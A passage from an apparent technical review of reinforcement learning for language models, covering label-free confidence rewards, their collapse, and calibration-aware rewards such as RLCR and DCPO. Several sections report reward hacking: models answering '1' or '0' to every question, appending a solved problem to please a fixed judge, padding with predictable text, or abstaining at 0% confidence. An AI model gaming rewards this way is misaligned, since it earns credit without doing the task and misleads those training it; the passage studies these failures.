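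The way the researchers asked for confidence probably contributed too. Zeng and colleagues asked for it in the question, so their models had the request in context while thinking. Damani and colleagues asked the binary-reward model for it only after the answer. When they instead prompted the same model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the level of the untrained model (0.40). On HotpotQA it fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The untrained model wrote its confidence as part of its response, so the apparent harm outside the training domain may be partly due to the change of prompt.

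Zeng and colleagues measured only the distilled models' stated confidence, and other confidence measures could give a different answer. The argument about answers A and B implies that reinforcement learning will raise answer probabilities and sampling agreement even where stated confidence doesn't change. Tu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning both sharpens the output distribution and raises stated confidence. For the claim about stated confidence they cite, among others, Mei and colleagues, who varied the thinking effort of finished models, not their training.

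Scale is the hardest explanation to test. The models whose confidence clearly rose had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and those whose confidence fell had 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in these comparisons, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on every benchmark, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The 14-billion-parameter models don't settle the question. Confidence didn't change in the distilled one. In the Qwen3-14B that Ma and colleagues trained, the average limit across the five mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.83 to 0.86, while ECE fell on all five.

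## What happens when the model's own confidence is the reward?

Rewarding a model for its own certainty usually raises accuracy for a while, sometimes by almost as much as rewarding correct answers does. If training continues, the model can become more certain without being right more often, and some models end up giving the same answer to every question. Few papers on this kind of training measure calibration, so the evidence about confidence comes mostly from one test of discrimination and from inferences about what the rewards encourage.

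Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs an answer key, and many questions don't have one. Label-free methods avoid this problem by computing the reward from the model's own outputs.

### Three rewards that need no answer key

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform. If *o* is a response, 𝒱 the vocabulary and *p*ᵢ(*j*) the probability of token *j* at position *i*, then

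$$\mathrm{SC}(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal V}\log\bigl(|\mathcal V|\,p_i(j)\bigr).$$

*U* gives every token the same probability, and KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Self-certainty resembles DeepConf's token score but averages over the whole vocabulary instead of the top few tokens.

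The training method, called Intuitor, has four steps:

1. The model writes seven responses to a question.
2. The software computes the self-certainty of each response.
3. GRPO scores each response by comparing its self-certainty with that of the rest of the group.
4. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

None of these steps checks whether the answer is right. When the reward comes from checked answers, seven wrong attempts all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them. When the reward is self-certainty, some of the seven wrong attempts will score above the group's average, and the model learns to write more like them.

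Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low entropy instead. Their method, RENT, also uses GRPO, with five responses per question. If *H* is the entropy of the model's prediction at one position, the reward for a response of *T* tokens is

$$R=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{j}p(j)\log p(j).$$

It reaches its maximum of 0 when the model is completely certain of every token.

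The third reward comes from a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample 64 responses to each question and treat the most common final answer as correct. Responses that match it earn 1 and the others earn 0, and the model then trains on 32 of the 64. The average reward across all 64 is the share that agree with the most common answer, so this method directly rewards sampling agreement. It is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the benchmark's own questions, without seeing the answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use the same reward but mostly train on separate sets of questions.

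### A four-token example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, only one of which leads to the right answer. The table gives entropy and self-certainty in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
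| 0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.14 | 2.97 |

For the second row, self-certainty is −¼(log 2.8 + 3 log 0.4) = 0.43. Moving to the third row raises it to 2.08 and cuts entropy from 0.94 to 0.17, so both rewards go up. Each reward rises by the same amount whether or not the first token is right. If it is wrong, the model earns a higher reward for cutting the right token's probability from 10% to 1%. A vote would have a similar effect, because the first token would nearly always win.

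In the last row, the first token's probability is still 0.97 and entropy barely moves, but self-certainty rises by more than 40% because two unlikely tokens became ten times less likely. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and the model would never write most of them at a given point, so self-certainty largely reflects how little probability the model gives those tokens.

### Why can accuracy rise anyway?

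Rewarding a model's certainty raises its accuracy if its more certain attempts at a question are also more often right. Let *π*(*y*) be the starting model's probability of a response *y*, *u*(*y*) the model's certainty in it, and *c*(*y*) equal to 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Under a KL penalty of weight *β*, the best policy has the same formula as with checked answers, except that certainty replaces correctness as the reward. Let *η* = 1/*β* be the strength of the push towards certainty.

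As *η* increases from zero, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\eta}\Pr(\text{right})\right|_{\eta=0}=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}(c,u).$$

Suppose 40% of attempts at a problem are correct, and they score one unit higher than the wrong ones. With *η* = 1, the share of correct attempts rises to 64%. If the wrong attempts score one unit higher instead, the share falls to 20%. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so real training follows this formula only roughly.

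The correlation between confidence and correctness has to hold among attempts at the same question, because this method compares each attempt only with the others. A model that is confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones may have a good AUROC over a whole benchmark without meeting this condition.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions under which rewarding low entropy is informative. The starting model must already assign a useful share of the probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the kind of question it will face. Both conditions describe the model at the start of training, so they may stop holding as training changes it.

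Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the entropy of tokens near the end of a response predicted accuracy much better than the entropy of tokens near the beginning, but the entropy of the final answer's tokens alone predicted it poorly. This fits the finding that a reasoning trace makes the model nearly certain of its final answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### Gains compared with checked answers

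Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on the MATH dataset, once with checked answers as the reward and once with self-certainty. The table gives accuracy (%) before training and after each kind of training. GSM8K contains school word problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming, which was not in the training data.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.2 / 74.7 / 71.1 | 9.0 / 56.0 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 5.6 / 9.9 |
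| 3 billion | 67.3 / 82.6 / 79.2 | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2 | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 55.3 / 82.9 / 87.3 | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 |
| 14 billion | 75.1 / 91.7 / 92.3 | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 |

Rewarding self-certainty came within 4 points of rewarding checked answers on both mathematics sets and sometimes did better. On programming, it did better for the two smaller models and about equally well for the larger ones.

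Much of this gain may come from learning to give one readable answer and stop, rather than from better reasoning. Before training, the smallest model mostly wrote repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model would solve a problem and then start on an unrelated one, and it scored lower on GSM8K than the model half its size.

Prabhudesai and colleagues included a control reward that only checks whether the answer is in the right format. They also tried a random reward of 0 or 1 and reran the vote and self-certainty methods, all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

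| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Low entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

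The format reward and the random reward each raised the average by 2.6 points, a third to a half of the gain from the three confidence rewards. The rest of the confidence rewards' gain is real but modest. RENT leads only because of the 30 AIME problems, and without them it nearly ties with the majority vote (65.4% versus 65.6%).

RENT and TTRL mostly train on their test questions, though without the answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues used separate training questions only for GSM8K. On that benchmark, RENT clearly beat the format reward for only one of six models, Mistral-7B, and the other five differences were a point or less. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that RENT doesn't perform as well as training with the correct answers.

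The gains in TTRL's own experiments are much larger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where its progress closely followed that of a model trained on the same questions with their answers. It did slightly worse on GPQA, falling from 29.1% to 27.7%. Reasoning models also improved, with the distilled DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B rising from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others, so it didn't just settle on answers to particular questions.

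### A reward that is 92% accurate

Zuo and colleagues explain that training works even when the vote picks the wrong answer because most of the rewards are still correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer on only 37% of the questions at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those a true answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the winning answer and correctly received a reward of 0, even when the winning answer was also wrong.

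The vote's 92% accuracy as a reward overstates how much the model can learn from it. The model got about 13% of these problems right, so a reward that gave 0 to every attempt would have been accurate about 87% of the time and taught it nothing. The attempts that earn a 1 matter more. At the start, the winning answer was wrong on 63% of the questions, so the vote reinforced only wrong attempts on those questions. Accuracy still tripled, probably because the model gained a lot on questions where the vote was right and had little accuracy to lose on the rest.

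The vote also discards how close it was. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting reduces dozens of responses to a single winning answer. A response that matches the winner earns a reward of 1 whether that answer received 10 of 64 votes or all 64.

### When certainty stops tracking correctness

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer on 40% of its attempts and the right answer on 30%. If the most common answer earns the reward, the wrong answer's score rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the right answer's falls at 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by a larger margin. A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 under this reward, whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement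 Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and its share of the vote grows.

That failure affects one question at a time, but Shafayat and colleagues found a worse one that spread across all questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on three mathematics datasets and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of the datasets, the model did about as well as it did when trained with checked answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps at about 75% of the level eventually reached with checked answers, then fell sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with 1, along with some incoherent text.

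The reward jumped when accuracy collapsed, because all the responses now agreed. The model's KL divergence from its starting point also rose abruptly. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base on the same dataset, and with the first model on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

They explain that the model collapses because giving every question the same response is an optimal policy under this reward. A model that solved every question correctly every time would also earn the maximum, but always answering "1" is much easier to learn. That may be why the collapse happens sooner with harder questions.

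Other groups report similar collapses. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 to science questions. When asked how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water, the model worked out the correct 68.4 g, then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three Qwen models trained on MATH declined sharply under majority voting.

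Rewards based on token probabilities tend to fail through repetition or padding. Zhao, Kang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a low-entropy reward, and after a few updates it wrote the same character in response to every question. Their printed formula has the opposite sign and would reward high entropy, but this is probably a mistake, since the collapse fits a low-entropy reward. The 3-billion-parameter model reached a similar peak with the low-entropy and self-certainty rewards, then declined steadily with the low-entropy reward while its responses grew longer. Padding can increase the low-entropy reward because entropy is averaged over tokens. If 100 tokens of working have an average entropy of 0.3 nats, adding 100 completely predictable tokens halves the average to 0.15.

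Self-certainty training was more stable in these tests, but it also failed under some conditions:

- Llama-3.2-3B-Base never rose above near-zero accuracy on MATH, probably because it didn't know the chat format.
- Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse when the learning rate was three times higher than the one that worked.
- Incomplete training questions pushed models towards repetitive text.
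- Using self-certainty directly as the training loss, without comparing responses, raised accuracy at first and then caused a collapse.

*No Free Lunch* (2025) re-evaluated several methods that use internal rewards and found that accuracy rose and then declined during training. It attributes this to a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence, by which it means a shift from high to low entropy. An "overconfident" model in this sense writes predictable, shallow reasoning, but its confidence doesn't necessarily exceed its accuracy. The methods' success depended heavily on the starting model's entropy. Models with extensive prior knowledge kept their gains even as their entropy fell. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether raising average self-certainty produces lasting gains, and proposes using the signal selectively.

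### Should the judge stay fixed?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the model that supplies the reward should change during training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues found that when a fixed copy of the base model scored the self-certainty of each response, the model in training learned by about step 100 to raise its reward by appending an extra, already solved problem to its answer. Accuracy then collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current version of the model did the scoring.

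Shafayat and colleagues found the reverse for voting. Votes collected once from the base model before training prevented the collapse and gave results comparable to the best of those from votes that changed during training.

The difference probably comes from what is held fixed. A fixed vote rewards the model for matching a set list of answers, many of them wrong, and padding doesn't help. A fixed self-certainty score depends on the whole text, so the model can keep searching for text that is predictable to the judge. On this view, a changing vote is the risky kind, because the model can change which answers are rewarded by agreeing with itself.

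Shafayat and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set (1% of DAPO was enough), and the second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. They could pick these without labels by taking the problems with the strongest initial agreement, and the model didn't collapse even after three passes through them. Other researchers change the vote itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an external tool to check popular answers, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal account of when such votes are reliable.

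### What is left of confidence as a signal?

The papers that introduced these rewards focus on accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that their models are "well-calibrated overall" but report no ECE or Brier score. Their evidence is that confidence and accuracy rose together during training. Since confidence was the reward, it would have risen in any successful run. A rise in both averages also doesn't show that the model was more confident in the answers it got right than in the ones it got wrong.

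Zhao, Kang and colleagues come closest to a proper test. They used the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on held-out questions from MATH-500. This tests discrimination, because dividing the U statistic by the number of pairs of right and wrong answers gives the AUROC. Both kinds of training raised self-certainty overall, and the model trained on self-certainty separated its right and wrong answers best. So rewarding a confidence measure doesn't immediately make it useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

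This result comes from a model that had trained for only about 58 steps, one pass through MATH, whereas the collapses on DAPO came much later in training. Self-certainty is also not a probability, so computing its ECE requires converting it into one first. If training raised the scores but preserved their ranking, a correction fitted to labelled data could still turn them into useful probabilities.

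Sampling agreement is more vulnerable under a vote because training maximises it. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On seven, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, its most common answer is wrong and appears 40% of the time, while the right answer appears 20% of the time. If training on the vote raises the most common answer to 100% on every question, the results are as follows.

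| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE of agreement | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Brier score of agreement | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| AUROC of agreement | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last three rows evaluate the most common answer, using its share of the responses as the confidence. A single response is now right much more often, and ECE has improved. But agreement among the responses no longer helps identify any of the three wrong answers, though it used to identify them all. No later correction can recover that information, because every question now has the same confidence.

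How far real models go in this direction depends on how long they train. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and for nearly every question its responses ended up all giving the same answer. Accuracy didn't collapse, probably because the model has nothing more to learn from a question once all its responses agree. But agreement of nearly 100% on right and wrong answers alike implies an ECE close to the error rate and an AUROC of about 0.5.

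Zuo and colleagues' run on the same questions seems to have stopped short of that. At the start, the most common answer had 16.6% of the responses on average and was right 37% of the time, so agreement was underconfident, with an ECE of at least 0.20. During training, the most common answer was rarely right on more than half the questions, but over 75% of the rewards stayed accurate. When the most common answer is wrong, every response that gives it earns a wrong reward, so such responses made up less than a quarter of the total. The most common answer must therefore have had less than half the responses, on average, on the questions where it was wrong. Agreement could still have helped to find errors at that point.

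After a full collapse, different measures of confidence give conflicting results. The model that always answered 1 had perfect sampling agreement, but the text before its answer was close to random, so its token entropy was very high. A user who relied on agreement would have trusted every answer, but the token probabilities would have revealed a problem. In the sucrose example, the model's working was a better guide than its final answer.

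None of the three rewards includes stated confidence. A majority vote is a binary reward based on the model's own answers, so it gives the model no more incentive to express uncertainty than checked answers do. Damani and colleagues found that training with checked answers pushed stated confidence towards 100%. Voting might do the same, but that would need testing. The safest confidence signals after label-free training are probably ones that training did not reward, such as how often the original model's answers to the same question agreed.

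## Can a model be trained to reason well and stay calibrated?

If rewarding only correct answers makes models overconfident, a reward that also scores their stated confidence should correct this. In open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it mostly does, at least on questions like those in training. It is less clear how well the correction carries over to other kinds of question, and whether it reduces accuracy.

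### Scoring the confidence as well as the answer

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of where the answer could be wrong, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R-(q-R)^2 .$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is

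$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2 .$$

The penalty (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when the stated confidence *q* equals the true chance *p* of being right. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance.

Under RLCR, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns an average reward of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and −0.40 if it states 100%. A binary reward would average 0.30 in both cases. RLCR still rewards guessing, since 0.09 is more than 0, but an honest guess has a low stated confidence.

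### Why the log score can fail

Other proper scoring rules also reward honest confidence, but some of them no longer reward correct answers. With the log score, the model earns 1 + log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If it states its true chance, the expected reward is

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier version | Expected reward, log version |
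|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence than by giving any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct, such as a coin flip at 50% confidence.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for the model to always prefer the likelier answer. If a correct answer is worth *λ*, and *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) are the penalties for stating confidence *p* in a correct and an incorrect answer, then *S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) must never exceed *λ*. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1. For the log score it is log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which has no upper limit as *p* approaches 0.

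They also built a small test of the problem, in which Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or answer −1 with 0% confidence. Trained with the log score, the model answered −1 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. Trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

On HotpotQA, a log-score version didn't collapse, but it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% versus 62.1%) and slightly worse calibrated. The small test's prompt had explicitly offered the escape, which probably made it easier to find.

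Rewarding calibration alone is riskier. When Damani and colleagues took a model trained with a binary reward and continued training it with only the Brier term, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

### Results on HotpotQA and other datasets

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B base model on the same 20,000 altered HotpotQA questions as in their binary-reward run. The classifier in the table is the separate model they trained to judge the binary-reward model's answers. The right-hand columns show averages over six datasets that the model did not train on.

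| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The classifier did almost as well on HotpotQA, but it requires a second large model, and its discrimination fell further on the other datasets.

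The reward improved calibration more than the analysis passage did. Without the analysis, the model's responses shrank from 249 to 113 tokens and its ECE rose only to 0.09. A binary-reward model that Damani and colleagues prompted to write the same kind of analysis had an ECE of 0.34.

The average over other datasets hides a shift in where the model errs. The next table gives ECE on each dataset for the untrained model, the binary-reward model and RLCR.

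| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE: untrained / binary / RLCR | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 / 0.88 / 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 / 0.60 / 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 / 0.61 / 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 / 0.38 / 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 / 0.09 / 0.30 | 0.73 |

RLCR is best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy is close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. On the easy commonsense questions it was underconfident, and its ECE was worse than that of either other model. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence on those questions was about 61%, compared with at most 46% on SimpleQA. Its accuracy differed by 79 points between the two datasets, so its confidence moved in the right direction but far too little. It seems to have learned how often it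 is right on HotpotQA as well as how to recognise a doubtful answer.

A SimpleQA question about who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 shows the improvement and its limits. All three models named the wrong person. The untrained model stated 95% confidence and the binary-reward model 100%. The RLCR model noted that the person it had named was not well known in the field and stated 25%.

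The benefit of RLCR also depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.38 after binary-reward training and 0.09 after RLCR. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning, with an ECE of 0.36 after binary-reward training and 0.23 after RLCR. Damani and colleagues suspect that models trained with a binary reward are poor starting points because their outputs have become less varied. If so, it would be harder to fix the calibration of an existing reasoning model with little extra training.

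### Does calibration learned on mathematics reach factual questions?

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. Because the model's own uncertainty analyses on mathematics were generic, they also tried a warm-up stage in which it first imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
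|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 58.3% / 0.43 / 0.50 | 15.2% / 0.84 / 0.53 |
| RLCR | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 | 61.0% / 0.10 / 0.67 | 12.0% / 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% / 0.08 / 0.78 | 55.6% / 0.06 / 0.72 | 11.4% / 0.40 / 0.60 |

Calibration carried over well to TriviaQA and poorly to SimpleQA. The RLCR model's mean confidence on SimpleQA was at most 66%, compared with at most 99% with the binary reward, so training on mathematics did lower its confidence on obscure facts. But it was probably about as confident on SimpleQA as on TriviaQA, where it was right five times as often. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.52, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the few right answers.

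The warm-up improved calibration on both factual datasets but lowered accuracy. Across all five non-mathematical datasets, the model was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

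### Do accuracy and calibration pull against each other?

Ma and colleagues object that one reward can't serve both goals well, because training an overconfident model to be more accurate conflicts with training it to be better calibrated.

Their argument treats confidence as a feature *φ*(*y*) of each response *y*, averaged over the responses the model might write. It assumes that more confident responses are more often right, so that Cov(*R*, *φ*) > 0. If *ℓ* is the calibration loss and *c* the mean confidence, they measure the alignment of the two training directions as

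$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi).$$

When the model is overconfident, a higher *c* increases the loss, so ∂*ℓ*/∂*c* is positive and the whole expression is negative. One way to lower a model's average confidence is to make its confident responses rarer, which are the ones that tend to be right.

Suppose half of a model's responses state 90% confidence and are right 60% of the time, and the other half state 70% and are right 20% of the time. Its mean confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 40%. If training reduces the share of 90%-confidence responses to a quarter, mean confidence falls to 75%, but accuracy falls to 30%.

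The example also reveals a gap in the proof. The shift widened the difference between confidence and accuracy from 40 to 45 points, so it made calibration worse. The derivation counts it as an improvement because it holds the accuracy target fixed while the model changes. If the loss is the squared gap between mean confidence and accuracy, *a*, and both can move, the alignment becomes

$$2(c-a)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)\bigr].$$

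Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance, and this expression is never negative for an overconfident model.

RLCR also scores each response against its own correctness, not against an average. At a stated confidence *q*, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*², a difference of 2*q*, compared with 1 under the binary reward. The Brier term therefore strengthens the push towards correct answers when the model states more than 50% confidence and weakens it below that. At 30%, for example, a right answer earns only 0.60 more than a wrong one.

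So there is a conflict on questions where the model has low confidence, though the total incentive never favours the wrong answer. An overconfident model has few such questions until training starts to correct its overconfidence.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Whatever the status of the proof, Ma and colleagues' remedy is sensible. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), splits each response into two blocks, one with the reasoning and answer and one with the confidence. The tokens in the first block receive only the usual reward for a correct answer. The confidence tokens receive

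$$-\Bigl|\,q-\bigl(\tfrac12\,G+\tfrac12\,R\bigr)\Bigr|,$$

where *G* is the share of right answers among the model's eight attempts at the question. Because the confidence reward can't alter the answer tokens, the model can't improve its calibration by answering badly on purpose.

The group's accuracy *G* is there to reduce noise. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, each attempt scores 0 or 1, while the average of eight attempts is usually much closer to 0.6.

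The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off.

| Training | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Binary reward | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Binary reward | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO reduced ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary training. Most of that reduction can't come from higher accuracy, because the upper limit on mean confidence fell to 0.74, from 0.95 for the binary-reward model that stated its confidence. DCPO's ECE is only slightly better than RLCR's, but its accuracy is 4.3 points higher. DCPO also better separated correct from incorrect answers on the 2025 AIME, with an AUROC of 0.951 versus 0.621, although the model solved only eight or nine of the 30 problems. On three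 programming benchmarks, it had about the same average accuracy as ordinary training (51.5% versus 51.4%) and reduced average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

These results are better than the theory behind them would predict. Ma and colleagues' theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and the absolute error in their reward is not one. Under that reward, a model that can't tell its correct attempts from its incorrect ones maximizes its expected reward by stating 85% confidence on a question it has a 70% chance of getting right, and 15% on one it has a 30% chance of getting right. Training may have stopped before confidence reached those extremes, or the model may have been able to tell which attempts were correct.

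Removing parts of the method made calibration worse. Merging the two rewards again raised ECE to 0.258 and lowered accuracy to 57.3%. Using only the group's accuracy as the target kept accuracy at 60.5% but raised ECE to 0.209, which suggests that the model needs feedback on individual attempts to learn which ones deserve low confidence.

Two groups got better results by training accuracy and confidence together than by adding calibration afterwards, whether or not they used one reward for both. When Ma and colleagues trained for accuracy first and calibration second, ECE was 0.223 and accuracy 56.3%. Damani and colleagues had tried something similar with a binary-reward model, applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy and its ECE fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

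### Why did only one group find a loss of accuracy?

Damani and colleagues say that calibration does not reduce accuracy, while Ma and colleagues found that RLCR did reduce it. The size of the loss depends on the comparison.

| Benchmark | Binary reward, no stated confidence | Binary reward, stated confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
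| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |

Just having to state its confidence lowered the binary-reward model's accuracy by about 3 points. Compared with the version that stated its confidence, RLCR was more accurate on the three easier tests, less accurate on the two AIME sets, and less than a point lower overall. The 7-point loss on the 2024 AIME is about two problems out of 30.

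Such losses are consistent with the theorem, which covers only which answer earns the most when the model states an honest confidence, not how quickly training finds better answers. Because the advantage of a right answer is 2*q*, low-confidence questions contribute less to learning than they would under a binary reward. That could slow progress, especially on hard problems, and Ma and colleagues stopped after about 120 steps. The effect would have been smaller for Damani and colleagues, because HotpotQA and the mathematics problems they selected were easier for their models.

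This explanation fits the table but not all the other results. With Qwen3-14B, RLCR trailed ordinary training by 2 to 7 points on all five benchmarks, including MATH-500. Standard GRPO would also cancel much of the effect, because it rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. Damani and colleagues removed that rescaling, and Ma and colleagues don't report whether they did too. If they didn't, their RLCR run may have had the problem Bereket and Leskovec identified, where rescaling pushes stated probabilities towards 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR's confidences collapsed towards extreme values, whereas Damani and colleagues found them spread over the whole range.

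Damani and colleagues could also have missed a small loss in accuracy, because their HotpotQA accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. A third group, Yu and colleagues, found mixed results in closed-book tests. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, RLCR's accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than that of binary-reward training for Llama and Mistral models, but about 2 points higher for a Qwen model.

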